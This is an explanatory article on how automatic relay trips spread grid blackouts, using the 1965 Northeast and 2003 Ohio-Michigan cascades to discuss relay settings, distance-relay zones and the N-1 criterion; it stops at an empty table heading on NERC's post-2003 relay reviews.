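# Cascading automatic protective trips in large power grid blackouts

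## Relays, breakers and why one disconnection can cause another

A cascading blackout is a large power failure that spreads through automatic disconnections. Power grids contain many relays, devices that measure current, voltage or frequency and signal a circuit breaker when the measurement crosses a set limit. The breaker, a heavy switch, then disconnects a line, a generator or a customer from the grid. Engineers call this disconnection a trip. Most trips cause no more than a flicker of the lights. Occasionally, one trip strains the rest of the grid enough to cause a second, the second causes a third, and a region loses power within minutes.

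Official investigators have documented three large cases in detail. On 9 November 1965, a single relay in Ontario led to a blackout that reached about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, according to the Federal Power Commission (1965), then the US regulator. On 14 August 2003, line failures in Ohio grew into a blackout across an area that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates was home to about 50 million people. On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade accompanied by rising voltage. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the first cascade of this kind in Europe.

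In a cascade, each disconnection raises the stress on the equipment still connected and so causes further disconnections. NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, has a formal definition. PS-Wiki's *Cascading* (2025) quotes it as an "uncontrolled successive loss of System Elements triggered by an incident at any location" that cannot be kept from spreading beyond an area determined in advance by studies. If planners expect a failure to black out one district and it blacks out only that district, the event is therefore an outage but not a cascade.

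### Balance, frequency and voltage

A large grid connects thousands of generators to millions of customers through a mesh of high-voltage lines. It runs mostly on alternating current, which goes through 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. All the conventional generators turn in step. The lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce power at the instant customers use it.

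The grid's frequency shows whether generation matches demand. When demand exceeds generation, the spinning machines make up the shortfall from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. If trips cut one part of the grid off from the rest, that part becomes an island and has to balance generation and demand with only the generators and customers inside it.

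Operators have little control over which lines carry the power. It divides among all the available paths, with more flowing where impedance is lower. When one line disconnects, its share shifts immediately to the others, even if this overloads them. Current heats a line, making it stretch and sag towards any trees below, so owners give each line a rating for normal use and often a higher one for emergencies.

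Voltage has to stay within a band. If it drops too far, motors run poorly and voltage can collapse across the whole area. If it rises too far, it overcomes the insulation and current arcs through the air. Voltage depends mostly on reactive power, the energy that alternating current moves in and out of the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and transformers. Equipment that consumes reactive power lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line consumes reactive power and a lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage can rise because less power is flowing, as it did in Spain according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances when lines are heavily loaded, so voltage, unlike frequency, depends mainly on local conditions.

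### One trip, step by step

A branch touching a power line, or lightning striking it, can cause a short circuit. Engineers call this a fault, a term that also covers a broken conductor. During the short circuit, current rises far above its usual level as it flows through the new path to the ground, and the voltage on the line drops.

A relay at each end of the line continuously measures the voltage and current. The most common type on transmission lines divides the voltage by the current. During a fault the voltage falls and the current rises, so the result drops steeply. When it enters the range that engineers have chosen, the relay signals its breaker, which pulls its contacts apart and interrupts the current. Once the breakers at both ends are open, the grid no longer feeds the fault. NERC's *Protection System Reliability* (2009), a technical paper on duplicate protection, gives typical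 times for a fast scheme of two cycles for the relay and two for the breaker, or about 0.07 seconds in total at 60 cycles a second.

Power then moves to the parallel lines, and generators that sped up or slowed down during the fault swing back and forth around their common speed. In a healthy grid, these swings die away within a few seconds.

In January 1964, the grid withstood the sudden loss of a large power plant. Wind blew sheet metal into a substation at the Paradise plant in Kentucky, causing a short circuit that separated the plant from the grid while it was generating 1,250 megawatts. The Federal Power Commission reported that the frequency dropped by only 0.05 cycles a second. Imports from neighbouring systems jumped at once from zero to 1,175 megawatts, and within four and a half minutes the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had made up the loss from its own generators.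 The only customers to lose power were some industrial ones supplied directly from the plant's switchyard.

Trips like these prevent expensive damage. An uncleared fault can melt conductors, start fires and wreck transformers. When the frequency is far from normal, a generator's turbine vibrates and its blades can break. Steam turbines are especially vulnerable, so their controls shut them down at high speeds that a hydroelectric plant would tolerate. These trips also help the grid as a whole, because an intact generator can return within hours or days, while a broken one may be out for a long time waiting for parts.

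### Failing to trip and tripping needlessly

Relay engineers use "dependability" to mean how certain a relay is to trip when it should, and "security" to mean how certain it is not to trip when it shouldn't. Security in this sense does not refer to protection against intruders. NERC includes speed in both definitions, so a relay that trips too slowly is less dependable, and one that trips faster than designed is less secure.

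A failure of dependability occurred in Phoenix, Arizona, on 14 June 2004. A line in the northwest of the city developed a fault, and a defect in the relaying left it in place for about 38 seconds, according to the US nuclear regulator (NRC, 2004). Other relays across the region responded to the disturbance by tripping a number of high-voltage lines, all three reactors at the Palo Verde nuclear station about 47 miles away, and six more generating units.

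The opposite error caused a blackout in January 1965, ten months before the famous Northeast blackout. A loose connection in a relay circuit at the Fort Randall power plant in South Dakota opened and cut off six generators, which had been producing only 240 megawatts in total. The Federal Power Commission found that this one connection led to a blackout across most of Iowa and parts of five other states, an area with about 2 million customers.

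It is hard to build a relay that avoids both mistakes, partly because of its setting, meaning the limit and the time delay at which it trips. A line that has fallen on dry ground may draw less current than a healthy line carries on a hot afternoon, so a limit low enough to catch the fallen line can also trip the healthy one. Similarly, a relay that waits out brief disturbances also takes longer to disconnect a real fault. In *Dependability Versus Security*, Pond, Lu and Mack (2009) describe an "age-old battle" over how sensitive to make relays without risking needless trips. They are engineers at a utility and a relay manufacturer, and have to choose these settings.

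Duplication runs into the trade-off as well. Take a relay that fails to trip in 1% of the cases where it should, and trips needlessly in 1% of the cases where it should not. If two or three such relays err independently of one another, the odds depend on how the engineer combines them:

| Arrangement | Fails to trip | Trips needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
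| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The second row is the usual kind of redundancy. NERC says, consistent with the arithmetic, that it makes failures to trip less common and needless trips more common. The last row adds a third relay to avoid this trade-off. This protects against a broken component but not against a badly chosen limit, because three working relays with the same wrong setting will all err at the same moment.

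### Backup relays and the single-loss rule

Breakers and relays sometimes fail, so engineers install backup relays, which trip if the equipment nearest the fault does not clear it. Some are in the same substation and open the neighbouring breakers. Others are at the far ends of adjoining lines. A backup relay normally waits so that the nearer equipment can act first. In one of NERC's examples the delay is 18 cycles, which increases the total trip time from 4 cycles to 22, or a little over a third of a second.

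How quickly a fault must be cleared depends on the generators nearby. During a fault they cannot deliver all their power, but steam or water keeps driving them, so they speed up. The critical clearing time is how long the fault can last before they fall out of step with the rest of the grid. NERC uses it to judge whether remote backup is adequate. If a line has a critical clearing time of 50 cycles and the remote relays clear every fault on it within 40, the owner does not have to change anything. If the critical time is 20 cycles and remote backup needs between 30 and 60, a single broken component can make the grid unstable, and the owner has to add a second fast protection scheme locally.

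Slow clearing of a short circuit led to a blackout in Florida on 26 February 2008. A field engineer diagnosing a faulty piece of equipment had disabled two levels of protection on it while it was still live, according to the US federal energy regulator (FERC, 2010). With both local levels disabled, relays elsewhere had to clear the short circuit that followed. They took about 1.7 seconds (FERC, 2009), roughly 25 times as long as the four cycles of a fast trip. The state lost 22 transmission lines, 4,300 megawatts of generation and 3,650 megawatts of customer demand.

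Remote backup also opens more lines than the fault requires, because the relays that respond are farther away. These relays need more sensitive settings, because a distant fault produces a weaker signal at the relay than a close one. A more sensitive setting brings the relay's limit closer to its readings on an ordinary busy day.

The grid's own margin is the other defence. Operators have to run the system so that it can survive the sudden loss of any one element, even the most important line or generator, while everything else stays within its emergency limits. Planners call this the N-1 criterion (N elements, minus one). After such a loss, operators had at most 30 minutes to adjust the grid so that it could survive the next one, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2004 description of the rule. A few areas kept enough margin for two losses at once, for example around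 a dense city or where a single lightning strike could take out two lines on the same towers. The standards that NERC summarised in 2009 allowed no loss of customers after a single failure, allowed planned disconnections after certain double failures, and allowed for the possible loss of both customers and generation in extreme events.

The N-1 criterion provides a fair argument for leaning towards dependability over security, and so towards more trips. A grid that meets the criterion can lose a healthy line to an oversensitive relay and keep running, while an uncleared fault can wreck equipment at any time. But this argument is based on one needless trip at a time, on a grid with its margin intact. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force warned that several failures in one area are likely to be "interdependent rather than random", and relays are one of the things that link them. Allowing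 thirty minutes between failures is reasonable when they are independent, but it doesn't help when the first trip causes the second within a second or two.

### Where the burden goes

If three identical parallel lines each carry 400 megawatts to a city, and each has a relay that trips at 550 megawatts, a fault on one line can disconnect all three. When the first line opens, the other two carry 600 megawatts each. If one of their relays acts slightly before the other, the last line carries the full 1,200 megawatts until it trips too, and the city loses power. The second and third lines had no faults and were not damaged, and their relays operated as set.

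Disconnecting other equipment causes different problems. When a generator trips, the grid loses its power and the frequency falls across the grid. Local voltage may also fall if the generator was supplying reactive power, or rise if it was absorbing it. Disconnecting customers helps when the grid is short of generation, but it makes high voltage worse because the lines then carry less power.

PS-Wiki's *Operating Reliability* (2025) quotes NERC's definition of the term, which requires a grid to withstand sudden disturbances while avoiding both cascading blackouts and damage to equipment. A protective trip usually serves both aims. On a strained grid the aims conflict, because a trip that protects one machine shifts its load to others. But a machine that stays connected too long may burn out, and its load then shifts to the others anyway.

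## Setting a trip level and keeping it up to date: the 1965 blackout

An engineer who sets a relay on a transmission line has to choose a trip level above the heaviest load the line will carry in service, or the relay will disconnect a healthy line. The level also has to be below the reading that the weakest dangerous fault would produce, or the relay will miss that fault.

To estimate the heaviest load, engineers have to start from what the line would carry on the busiest day after a neighbouring line had tripped, and add a margin for ordinary fluctuation. The highest figure in last year's records is not enough on its own. A backup relay that also covers the next line must have its limit set lower than a relay that protects only its own line.

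The load on a line can rise towards the relay's trip level after an engineer has set it, because demand grows or because a power plant closes for repairs and the replacement power arrives by a different route. The relay does nothing until the load reaches that level, so someone has to keep comparing the two. In Ontario, a setting from January 1963 was still in force in November 1965, when the load had almost reached it.

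### The backup relays at Niagara

Ontario Hydro, the province's public utility, owned the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant on the Canadian bank of the Niagara River. In 1965, five 230-kilovolt lines carried power north from the plant to the Toronto area, and two more crossed the river to the United States. Each northbound line had primary relays to detect short circuits and a backup relay dating from 1951.

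In 1956 one of these lines developed a fault and its breaker failed to open. According to the Federal Power Commission, Beck lost all its generation, and parts of Ontario and northwestern New York lost power. This was a failure of dependability, and Ontario Hydro responded by expanding the role of its backup relays. From January 1963 they had to disconnect the line if the primary relays at Beck failed, or if a breaker stuck at Beck or at Burlington, further down the line.

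To do the second job, the relays had to detect faults beyond the next switching point. F. Stewart Brown, the engineer who headed the Commission's power bureau, testified that they reached nearly 200% of the length of the line (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *Northeast Power Failure*, 1966). Faults that far away produce weak signals, so Ontario Hydro set the relays to trip at about 375 megawatts.

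This limit was unrelated to the lines' capacity. Joseph Swidler, the Commission's chairman, told the same committee that the lines could carry perhaps double the load at which they tripped. In 1963 the difference hardly mattered, because the lines carried much less than 375 megawatts.

By the autumn of 1965 the Beck lines carried far more power than before. Breakdowns at Lakeview, a new steam plant near Toronto, had left Ontario short of reserves, and the province was importing extra power from the United States over these lines. Demand was also rising towards its winter peak. Hackaday's *The Great Northeast Blackout Of 1965* cites a more gradual cause as well, the growth of new suburbs around Toronto and Hamilton.

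Ontario Hydro's officials told the Commission that the system's operators did not know about the 375-megawatt setting. At the House hearing, Representative James Harvey asked why they didn't, and whether they would have gone on adding load until the relays tripped. Brown answered that Ontario Hydro had since reset the relays, but did not explain why the operators hadn't known. One likely reason is that they did not use the figure in their ordinary work. The limit was lower than the line's capacity and existed only in the relay and in the records of whoever had set it. An operator who judged a line by its capacity would have seen nothing alarming in a load of 350 megawatts.

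On the afternoon of 9 November, the average flow on one of the five lines reached 356 megawatts, which left a margin of 19 megawatts, or about 5%. Power flows always vary a little, and at 5:16:11 p.m. the flow reached the limit and the backup relay disconnected the line. According to the Commission's log of events, this followed an adjustment to equipment controlling the flow between Ontario and New York at the St. Lawrence power plant, far to the east. With a proper margin, neither the adjustment nor the normal variation in flow would have tripped the line.

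### How much load is too much

Losing one line would have been harmless if the other four could have taken on its load without tripping. Whether they could is easy to calculate if the lines share the load equally.

Suppose that n lines each carry a load P, and that each has a relay that trips above a setting S. The total load is nP. When one line opens, the remaining n − 1 lines each carry nP/(n − 1). They stay connected only if this is no more than S, which means that

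P ≤ S × (n − 1)/n.

With two lines, each can safely carry half the trip setting, and with three, each can carry two-thirds. The five lines at Beck could each safely carry four-fifths of the 375-megawatt setting, or 300 megawatts.

The table gives the load on each remaining line for two totals. The first assumes that each of the five lines carried 356 megawatts, as the first one to trip did. The second is 1,500 megawatts, the Commission's approximate figure for the five lines' combined load.

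| Lines still connected | Load per line, total 1,780 MW | Load per line, total 1,500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 356 MW | 300 MW |
| 4 | 445 MW | 375 MW |
| 3 | 593 MW | 500 MW |
| 2 | 890 MW | 750 MW |
| 1 | 1,780 MW | 1,500 MW |

The loss of one line puts the other four 70 megawatts over their setting with the higher total, and exactly at it with the lower one, leaving no margin for fluctuation. Swidler's testimony gives slightly more detail, with about 1,060 megawatts coming from Beck and 470 from the United States. The total of 1,530 megawatts is about 383 for each of four lines, just enough to trip them.

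The table assumes that the five lines shared the load equally, which was not quite true. If the total was 1,500 megawatts and the first line carried 356, the other four averaged only 286. The real loads would also have differed from those in the table because lines differ in impedance and power swings briefly after one opens. An engineer checking an actual set of lines would calculate each flow separately. But the rough calculation is enough to show that the lines were in danger well before any of them reached 375 megawatts. Once the average load passed 300, the five lines could no longer survive the loss of one, though everything would have appeared normal until one opened.

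The first relay was only one of several things that could have started the cascade. Harvey pressed this point at the hearing, asking about tornadoes, plane crashes and sabotage. A lightning strike might have been harmless, because the breakers at Beck could open and close again within about a third of a second. But Brown conceded that a lasting short circuit on one line would have had an effect similar to the trip on 9 November. The lines north of Beck therefore failed the N-1 criterion even before the relay tripped.

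By the formula, a load of 356 megawatts required a setting of five-fourths of that load, or 445 megawatts, plus a margin. The lines could have carried that much power. But if 375 megawatts was about the highest setting that still detected the distant faults, Ontario Hydro could not have chosen a single setting in November 1965 that both allowed the load and detected those faults.

Ontario Hydro's remedy fits this reading. It raised the settings within days, according to Invention & Technology's *Learning from the Big Blackouts*. Brown told the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce that he believed the relays now tripped at 500 megawatts or more, and that their reach had shrunk to 125% of the line's length. By the same formula, a 500-megawatt setting allows 400 megawatts on each of five lines. But the relays no longer covered the more distant faults, so Ontario Hydro again accepted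 part of the risk it had tried to remove after 1956.

### From five open lines to four islands

The other four lines opened 0.9, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.7 seconds after the first, according to the cycle counts in the Commission's log. No operator could have stepped in that quickly. The log shows that a different type of relay opened the last two lines. By then each would have been carrying 750 megawatts or more, roughly the most that Swidler thought a line could carry. The cascade began at a load the lines could carry safely, but within about two seconds it had probably overloaded the remaining lines.

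The water turbines on both banks of the river kept turning. About 1,500 megawatts that had been going north now had to go south and east through New York, whose lines were already carrying about 1,800 megawatts from the American plant at Niagara. At first the generators could deliver much less power than before, so they sped up. Then their output rose again rapidly, but they were now out of step with most of the other generators on the grid. The Commission concluded that this instability directly caused the break-up of New York's main transmission system.

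Half a second after the last Beck line opened, the tie between Ontario and New York at Massena, on the St. Lawrence River, overloaded and tripped. At 0.9 seconds, the two 345-kilovolt lines between Rochester and Syracuse opened, along with several smaller lines and the connections to Pennsylvania and New Jersey. At about 1.3 seconds, two lines from New York's St. Lawrence plant tripped, and a planned disconnection of five of its generators kept the rest running for local industry.

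Within four seconds of the first trip, the region had split into four islands. Ontario was badly short of generation and broke into three further pieces, disconnecting about 3,800 megawatts of demand. The area around the St. Lawrence plant stayed in service. Western New York, around Niagara, had far more generation than it could use. The fourth island covered the rest of New York and most of New England, and its upstate part was initially about 1,100 megawatts short of generation.

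Two relays on the lines across the river between Beck and the United States might have limited the damage, but they did not trip. Their limit was 864 megawatts, with a time delay, and New York's transmission system broke up in less than a second, before the delay had run out. A faster setting might have kept the surge out of New York, but it might also have separated the two systems during brief swings that they could have survived together, when one needed help from the other. After the blackout, utilities on the American side decided to accept that risk, and Invention & Technology reports that they added relays to break the connection if another surge came from Ontario.

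Excess generation then raised the frequency in the island around Niagara, and the generators' own protection shut them down. Automatic governors shut down the steam plants at Huntley and Dunkirk to protect their turbines. Beck followed within a minute and a half. Hydraulic machinery moved its turbines' water gates back and forth to follow the violent changes in load, using up the oil supply until the pressure was too low to work the gates properly. Relays designed for that emergency closed the gates, and ten of Beck's generating units stopped. Across the river, overspeed controls shut down five more units.

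These trips turned the surplus of generation into a shortage, and the frequency, which had been too high, fell. At 58.5 cycles a second, underfrequency relays finally opened the two lines across the river. Each shutdown made sense for the plant concerned, since a turbine with broken blades or gates that no longer respond is dangerous to run. But nobody had arranged for the plants to shut down one at a time, or for the shutdowns to end once generation matched demand.

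New York City and most of New England held on for several minutes before they too lost power, by about 5:28 p.m.

### A working relay with an outdated setting

The relay blamed for the 1965 blackout tripped at about 375 megawatts, as it was set to do. Popular histories often wrongly say it was broken. Baruch College's *The Northeast Blackout* attributes the blackout to "a faulty relay", RICHES's *The Great Northeast Blackout of 1965* to "a single faulty relay", and EBSCO's *Power Failure of 1965* to a defective one.

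The cause took six days to find, partly because no part had broken. After most large failures, investigators can look for a burnt transformer or a fallen wire, but in 1965 each utility checked its equipment and found nothing wrong. The Commission's experts had to reconstruct the flows of power from a large number of recording charts, and they traced the blackout's origin to Beck on 15 November.

*When the Northeast Went Dark 50 Years Ago* blames human error instead, which is closer to the truth but does not specify the error. The 1963 setting was reasonable for that year's loads. Swidler described it as an extra protection against one hazard that created another when the load grew. A white paper from a US national laboratory, *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, similarly says the Beck relays were set below line loadings that were unusually high but still safe. It adds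 that relays can appear to be at fault in almost every major disturbance since 1965, but a closer look may reveal settings that no longer match grid conditions.

Finding the problem required comparing the relay's setting with the load on the line, and with the load the line would carry if a neighbouring line were lost. A workshop test would not have revealed the danger, because such a test only checks the relay against its setting. Replacing the relay would not have helped Ontario Hydro either, because the relay was not defective and a new one with the same setting would have tripped too.

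### Reviewing the settings

The Commission concluded that the spread of the failure was "not inevitable". Other American grids had absorbed sudden losses of a similar size, including that of the Paradise plant in Kentucky the year before. But utilities in the northeast had never studied an emergency as large as the simultaneous loss of all five lines from Beck. Swidler told the House hearing that slightly different arrangements or decisions could have produced a completely different result.

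This is a judgement about what might have happened, and the Commission reached it in less than a month, before the computer studies it had called for were complete. It seems most reliable for the first step, because the load on 9 November would not have tripped the Beck relays if they had been set at 500 megawatts. It is harder to say how far the later stages would have gone if the five lines had opened anyway. The Commission thought only that better protection or clearer instructions could "possibly" have confined the blackout to Ontario and upstate New York.

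The Commission recommended that companies immediately check the settings of relays that controlled major facilities, and establish procedures for reviewing them frequently as circumstances changed. It also wanted neighbouring companies to work together on settings, warning that a setting chosen by one company outside a coordinated plan could be disastrous. Swidler told the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce that he believed each company in the region then set its own criteria. The New York utilities had no say in the trip level Ontario Hydro had chosen, although they had a large stake in it. The Commission wanted joint planning groups and new studies that assumed more severe simultaneous failures.

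The Commission could not order any of this because it had no specific responsibility for the reliability of American utilities and no jurisdiction over Ontario Hydro. Its fuller report in 1967 made 34 recommendations and again called for coordinated planning and operation (Friedlander, 1968, *Prevention of power failures*). President Johnson (1965), in *Statement by the President in Response to Federal Power Commission Report*, wanted the work to continue until widespread failures were "not only improbable but impossible". But the Commission said there could be no absolute assurance against another blackout of this size.

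Reviewing the setting "frequently", as advised, might not have been enough. The load at Beck had become unusually heavy only in recent months, largely because of breakdowns at another plant, so an annual review could have approved the setting in the spring and missed the danger that had developed by November. Increases in load should also have prompted a review. A natural threshold was 300 megawatts per line, the level at which losing one of the five lines would cause the other four to trip. An alarm at that level would have alerted the operators while all five lines were still connected and there was time to reduce the flow.

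## Telling a fault from a heavy load: the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, backup relays disconnected fourteen important lines in and around Ohio and Michigan in less than five minutes. Most of the lines had no fault. The relays, like those at Beck in 1965, were meant to detect faults beyond the next switching point. Heavy load and low voltage produced the same readings as a distant short circuit.

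### How a distance relay locates a fault

A distance relay, or impedance relay, is a common line relay that divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance, Z = V/I, in ohms. V is the voltage at the relay's end of the line, and I is the current entering the line. During a short circuit, the current flows through the stretch of line between the relay and the fault, so Z is roughly the impedance of that stretch. Because each mile of line adds about the same impedance, the relay can trip for faults within a chosen distance using only measurements from its own substation.

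Engineers set as many as three zones at each end of a line. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2009) gives the zones' usual reach, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gives the delay for zone 3. The last column applies these figures to an invented line with an impedance of 50 ohms. The longest line beyond its far end has an impedance of 75 ohms, and the owner has added a 20% margin in zone 3.

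| Zone | Reach | Delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the line | None intended | 40 ohms |
| 2 | 125% of the line | Short | 62.5 ohms |
| 3 | The line and all of the longest line beyond it, plus a margin | 1 to 2 seconds | 150 ohms |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end because the relay's measurements and the owner's data about the line are inexact. If it covered the full length, the relay might trip instantly for a fault just beyond the line. Zone 2 covers the last fifth, but a fault near the far substation could be on this line or the next. The zone 2 relay therefore trips only after a delay, so that if the fault is on the next line, that line's own zone 1 relay clears it first.

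Zone 3 is the remote backup for a relay or breaker that fails on the next line. Unlike local backup, it does not depend on any equipment in the substation where the failure occurred. A dead battery there could disable both the main relays and the local backup.

### Why a heavy load can give the same reading

A line in normal service also has a voltage and a current, so a distance relay always has a reading. The reading is usually far outside every zone, but it gets smaller as the current rises or the voltage falls.

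Distance relays also distinguish loads from faults by how far the alternating current lags behind the voltage, as it usually does. Engineers express this lag as an angle, with 90 degrees for a quarter of a cycle. It is close to 90 degrees during a short circuit on a high-voltage line, and much smaller for power on its way to customers. Engineers plot each reading as a point, with its size as the distance from the origin and its lag as the direction. On a traditional relay, the zone is a circle that passes through the origin and extends furthest in the direction of a fault. If the circle is 150 ohms across at 90 degrees, it reaches 150 × sin θ ohms at a lag of θ, which is 75 ohms at 30 degrees.

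A 345-kilovolt line has about 199 kilovolts between each conductor and the ground. The next table gives the readings for three loads on the invented line, each with a lag of 30 degrees.

| Current | Voltage | Apparent impedance | Zone 3 relay reaching 75 ohms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 amperes | 100% | 199 ohms | Does not trip |
| 2,600 amperes | 100% | 77 ohms | Does not trip |
| 2,600 amperes | 90% | 69 ohms | Trips |

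None of these cases involves a fault. In the last one, a 10% drop in voltage is enough to disconnect the line. For a fault at the far end of the neighbouring line, the relay would measure 125 ohms, assuming that no other line fed the fault. The heavy load therefore gives a lower reading than the fault that zone 3 is meant to detect, so only the angle can distinguish the two.

The table also understates the effect of low voltage, because it keeps the current constant. If customers keep drawing the same power at a lower voltage, the current rises and the apparent impedance falls with the square of the voltage, so a 20% drop in voltage reduces the impedance by 36%. Heavy flows of reactive power make the problem worse by increasing the current's lag behind the voltage. At a lag of 45 degrees, the relay in the example reaches 106 ohms instead of 75.

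Zone 3's time delay does not solve this. One or two seconds is long enough for another relay to clear a fault, but an overload can last for an hour.

### From Sammis-Star to the separation of the Northeast

By 4 p.m. on 14 August, FirstEnergy, the utility serving Cleveland and Akron, had lost three 345-kilovolt lines to short circuits through trees. The alarms in its control room were out of order. The power those lines had carried moved to smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which began to fail too, and to another 345-kilovolt line called Sammis-Star.

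At 4:05:57 p.m., a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, operating as its designers intended. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, and its reactive flow was almost ten times as high as earlier in the day. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no fault on the line and no major power swing at the time.

This cut the 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the southeast. For the next three minutes, the grid stabilized after each loss. At 4:08:59 a line through central Ohio, Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum, opened. The Task Force counted it among the zone 3 trips, but according to its detailed log, the line first tripped on a real short circuit to ground, its breakers reclosed, and a zone 3 relay caused only one of the later trips.

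The next loss did much more damage. At 4:09:06 a zone 3 relay opened the East Lima-Fostoria Central line, where current was high and voltage was 80% of normal. This cut the main path from the south and west to Cleveland and Toledo. The flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area jumped from about 200 megawatts to 2,300, and the flow from Michigan into Ontario reversed direction. Automatic load shedding at low voltage might have relieved the lines at about this point, but northeast Ohio did not have it.

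The grid held for another 90 seconds, but from 4:10:36 relays opened one line after another across Michigan. Some were zone 2 relays that their owners had set like zone 3 relays, reaching past the line by more than 200%, but with no intentional delay. In the Task Force's simulation, the lines bringing power into the region from western and northern Michigan were not overloaded before they tripped, so sudden surges and falling voltage are a more likely explanation for these trips than the sustained overload that had opened Sammis-Star.

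At 4:10:38.6 a zone 3 relay at Perry, on Lake Erie, opened the last 345-kilovolt line from northern Ohio to Pennsylvania. Detroit, Cleveland and Akron could now draw outside power only through Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan, which had been between 250 and 350 megawatts, rose almost at once to 3,700. The power came counter-clockwise around Lake Erie, from Pennsylvania and New Jersey through New York and Ontario. About a second later, after Toledo and Cleveland had separated from Detroit, the flow reversed and 2,100 megawatts went back east.

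The surge then tripped the lines whose opening stopped the blackout from spreading. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 177 and 207 miles long, opened at 4:10:39. Zone 1 covers a fixed share of its own line, so a longer line has a larger zone in ohms, and a power swing is more likely to enter it. Zone 1 relays have no timer, so even a brief swing into the zone causes a trip. The ties between New York and Ontario, and between Ontario and Michigan, are only about two miles long and trip much less easily.

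At 4:10:45 a pair of 104-mile lines along the north shore of Lake Superior also opened, as did a 69-mile line between New Jersey and New York, the last major link between the Northeast and the rest of the eastern grid. The New Jersey–New York line was carrying 4,500 amperes at 79% of its normal 500 kilovolts, which gave an apparent impedance of about 51 ohms. New York, New England, most of Ontario, eastern Michigan and a corner of New Jersey were now an electrical island, 4 minutes and 48 seconds after the loss of Sammis-Star.

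The island was short of generation, and most of it went dark within a few minutes as power plants tripped and the island broke into smaller ones. But the cascade could no longer reach the grid to the south and west. The far northwest of Ontario also avoided the blackout, because the trips along Lake Superior had left it connected to Manitoba and Minnesota.

The relays that made this separation responded to a power surge as if it were a fault, just as relays in Michigan had done seconds before. No operator decided where the grid should split. The separation helped the areas outside because they still had enough generation, or enough connections to other areas, to supply their customers, whereas the trips in Ohio and Michigan cut cities off from the power they were using. Distance also helped, because swings weaken as they travel. The denser 500- and 765-kilovolt networks further south also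 absorbed the swings better than the sparse lines of western Ohio and Michigan.

### If the lines had stayed connected

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that if the zone 2 and zone 3 relays had not tripped so quickly, each heavily loaded line might have lasted as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it heated up, sagged into something and short-circuited. A relay would then have had a real fault to clear. One line in Ohio, Dale-West Canton, had lasted 20 minutes that afternoon at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. The Task Force thought that even 15 minutes might have been enough for someone to recognise the problem and shed load.

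It did not give an exact delay, which depends on the wind, the load and the clearance under every span. But the wider grid could tolerate a delay, since by the Task Force's account it remained stable until at least 4:10:38. Voltages around Cleveland and Akron were low but steady, because the area had just enough reactive power. The relays were therefore disconnecting lines that would not otherwise have failed within seconds.

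It is less clear whether anyone would have used the time. FirstEnergy had already been losing lines for an hour without its operators understanding the situation, and their alarms would still not have been working at 4:20. The Task Force named automatic load shedding at low voltage as one possible response, but northeast Ohio had no equipment for it, so people would have had to notice the overloads some other way and then agree to black out part of Ohio. The extra minutes for each line also could not simply be added together, because several overloaded lines would have been heating at the same time.

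An overloaded line left in service can sag into a tree after 20 minutes and suffer a real short circuit, and overheating can permanently weaken the conductor. On 14 August that damage would have been minor compared with the blackout, but an owner who sets a relay to ignore overloads has to accept the risk every day.

### Causing a blackout and accelerating it

The Task Force concluded that the zone 2 and zone 3 trips in Ohio and Michigan greatly expanded the blackout and sped it up, but did not cause it. NERC came to a similar conclusion in its own investigation. It counted a deficiency as a cause only if the blackout could not have happened without it, and if it was sufficient together with the other causes. FirstEnergy's uncut trees, its operators' lack of awareness and poor support from the regional coordinators all met both conditions. NERC listed the effects of zone 3 relays among the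 "other deficiencies", for further investigation.

NERC looked for causes only before 4:05:57, when Sammis-Star was lost, because it judged that the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop after that with the protection and controls then installed. This cutoff is reasonable if the aim is to find out who should have acted differently that afternoon. But the installed protection included zone 3 relays, one of which had disconnected Sammis-Star. If the Task Force is right that slower trips might have left time to contain the failure, the relay settings come close to meeting NERC's own test, at least for the blackout outside Ohio.

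Relay settings did not cause the trouble around Cleveland and Akron, where trees had already taken out three major lines and smaller ones were failing before the first zone 3 trip. Without those settings, though, Detroit, Toronto and New York might well have kept their power. The Task Force wrote that the speed of the trips had removed any possibility of limiting the cascade after 4:05:57, which is hard to reconcile with treating the relays as a side issue.

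NERC, the utilities' trade association EEI and the western reliability body WECC later made the stronger claim that the 345-kilovolt lines would not have tripped in 2003 if the standard written after the blackout had already been in force. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) records this argument, which they made while opposing an extension of the standard to lower-voltage lines. They also said that the 138-kilovolt lines had failed only because the larger lines nearby had tripped.

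The claim cannot be right for the three lines that touched trees, because those had real faults and any properly set relay would have disconnected them. It is plausible for Sammis-Star and East Lima-Fostoria Central. In a paper on zone 3, Suwannakarn and Hoonchareon make a related mistake when they write that the 2003 blackout originated in a false trip by one of these relays. FirstEnergy had already been losing major lines for an hour by the time that relay tripped.

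### Checking the relays and setting a margin

After the blackout, NERC told owners to check every zone 3 relay on lines of 230 kilovolts and above, and to fix any that could trip on load in an extreme emergency. A second review covered the other relays that might respond to load on high-voltage lines. NERC's *Protection System Review Program* (2006) gives the results of both reviews, counting each end of a line as a terminal.

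| | Zone 3 review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
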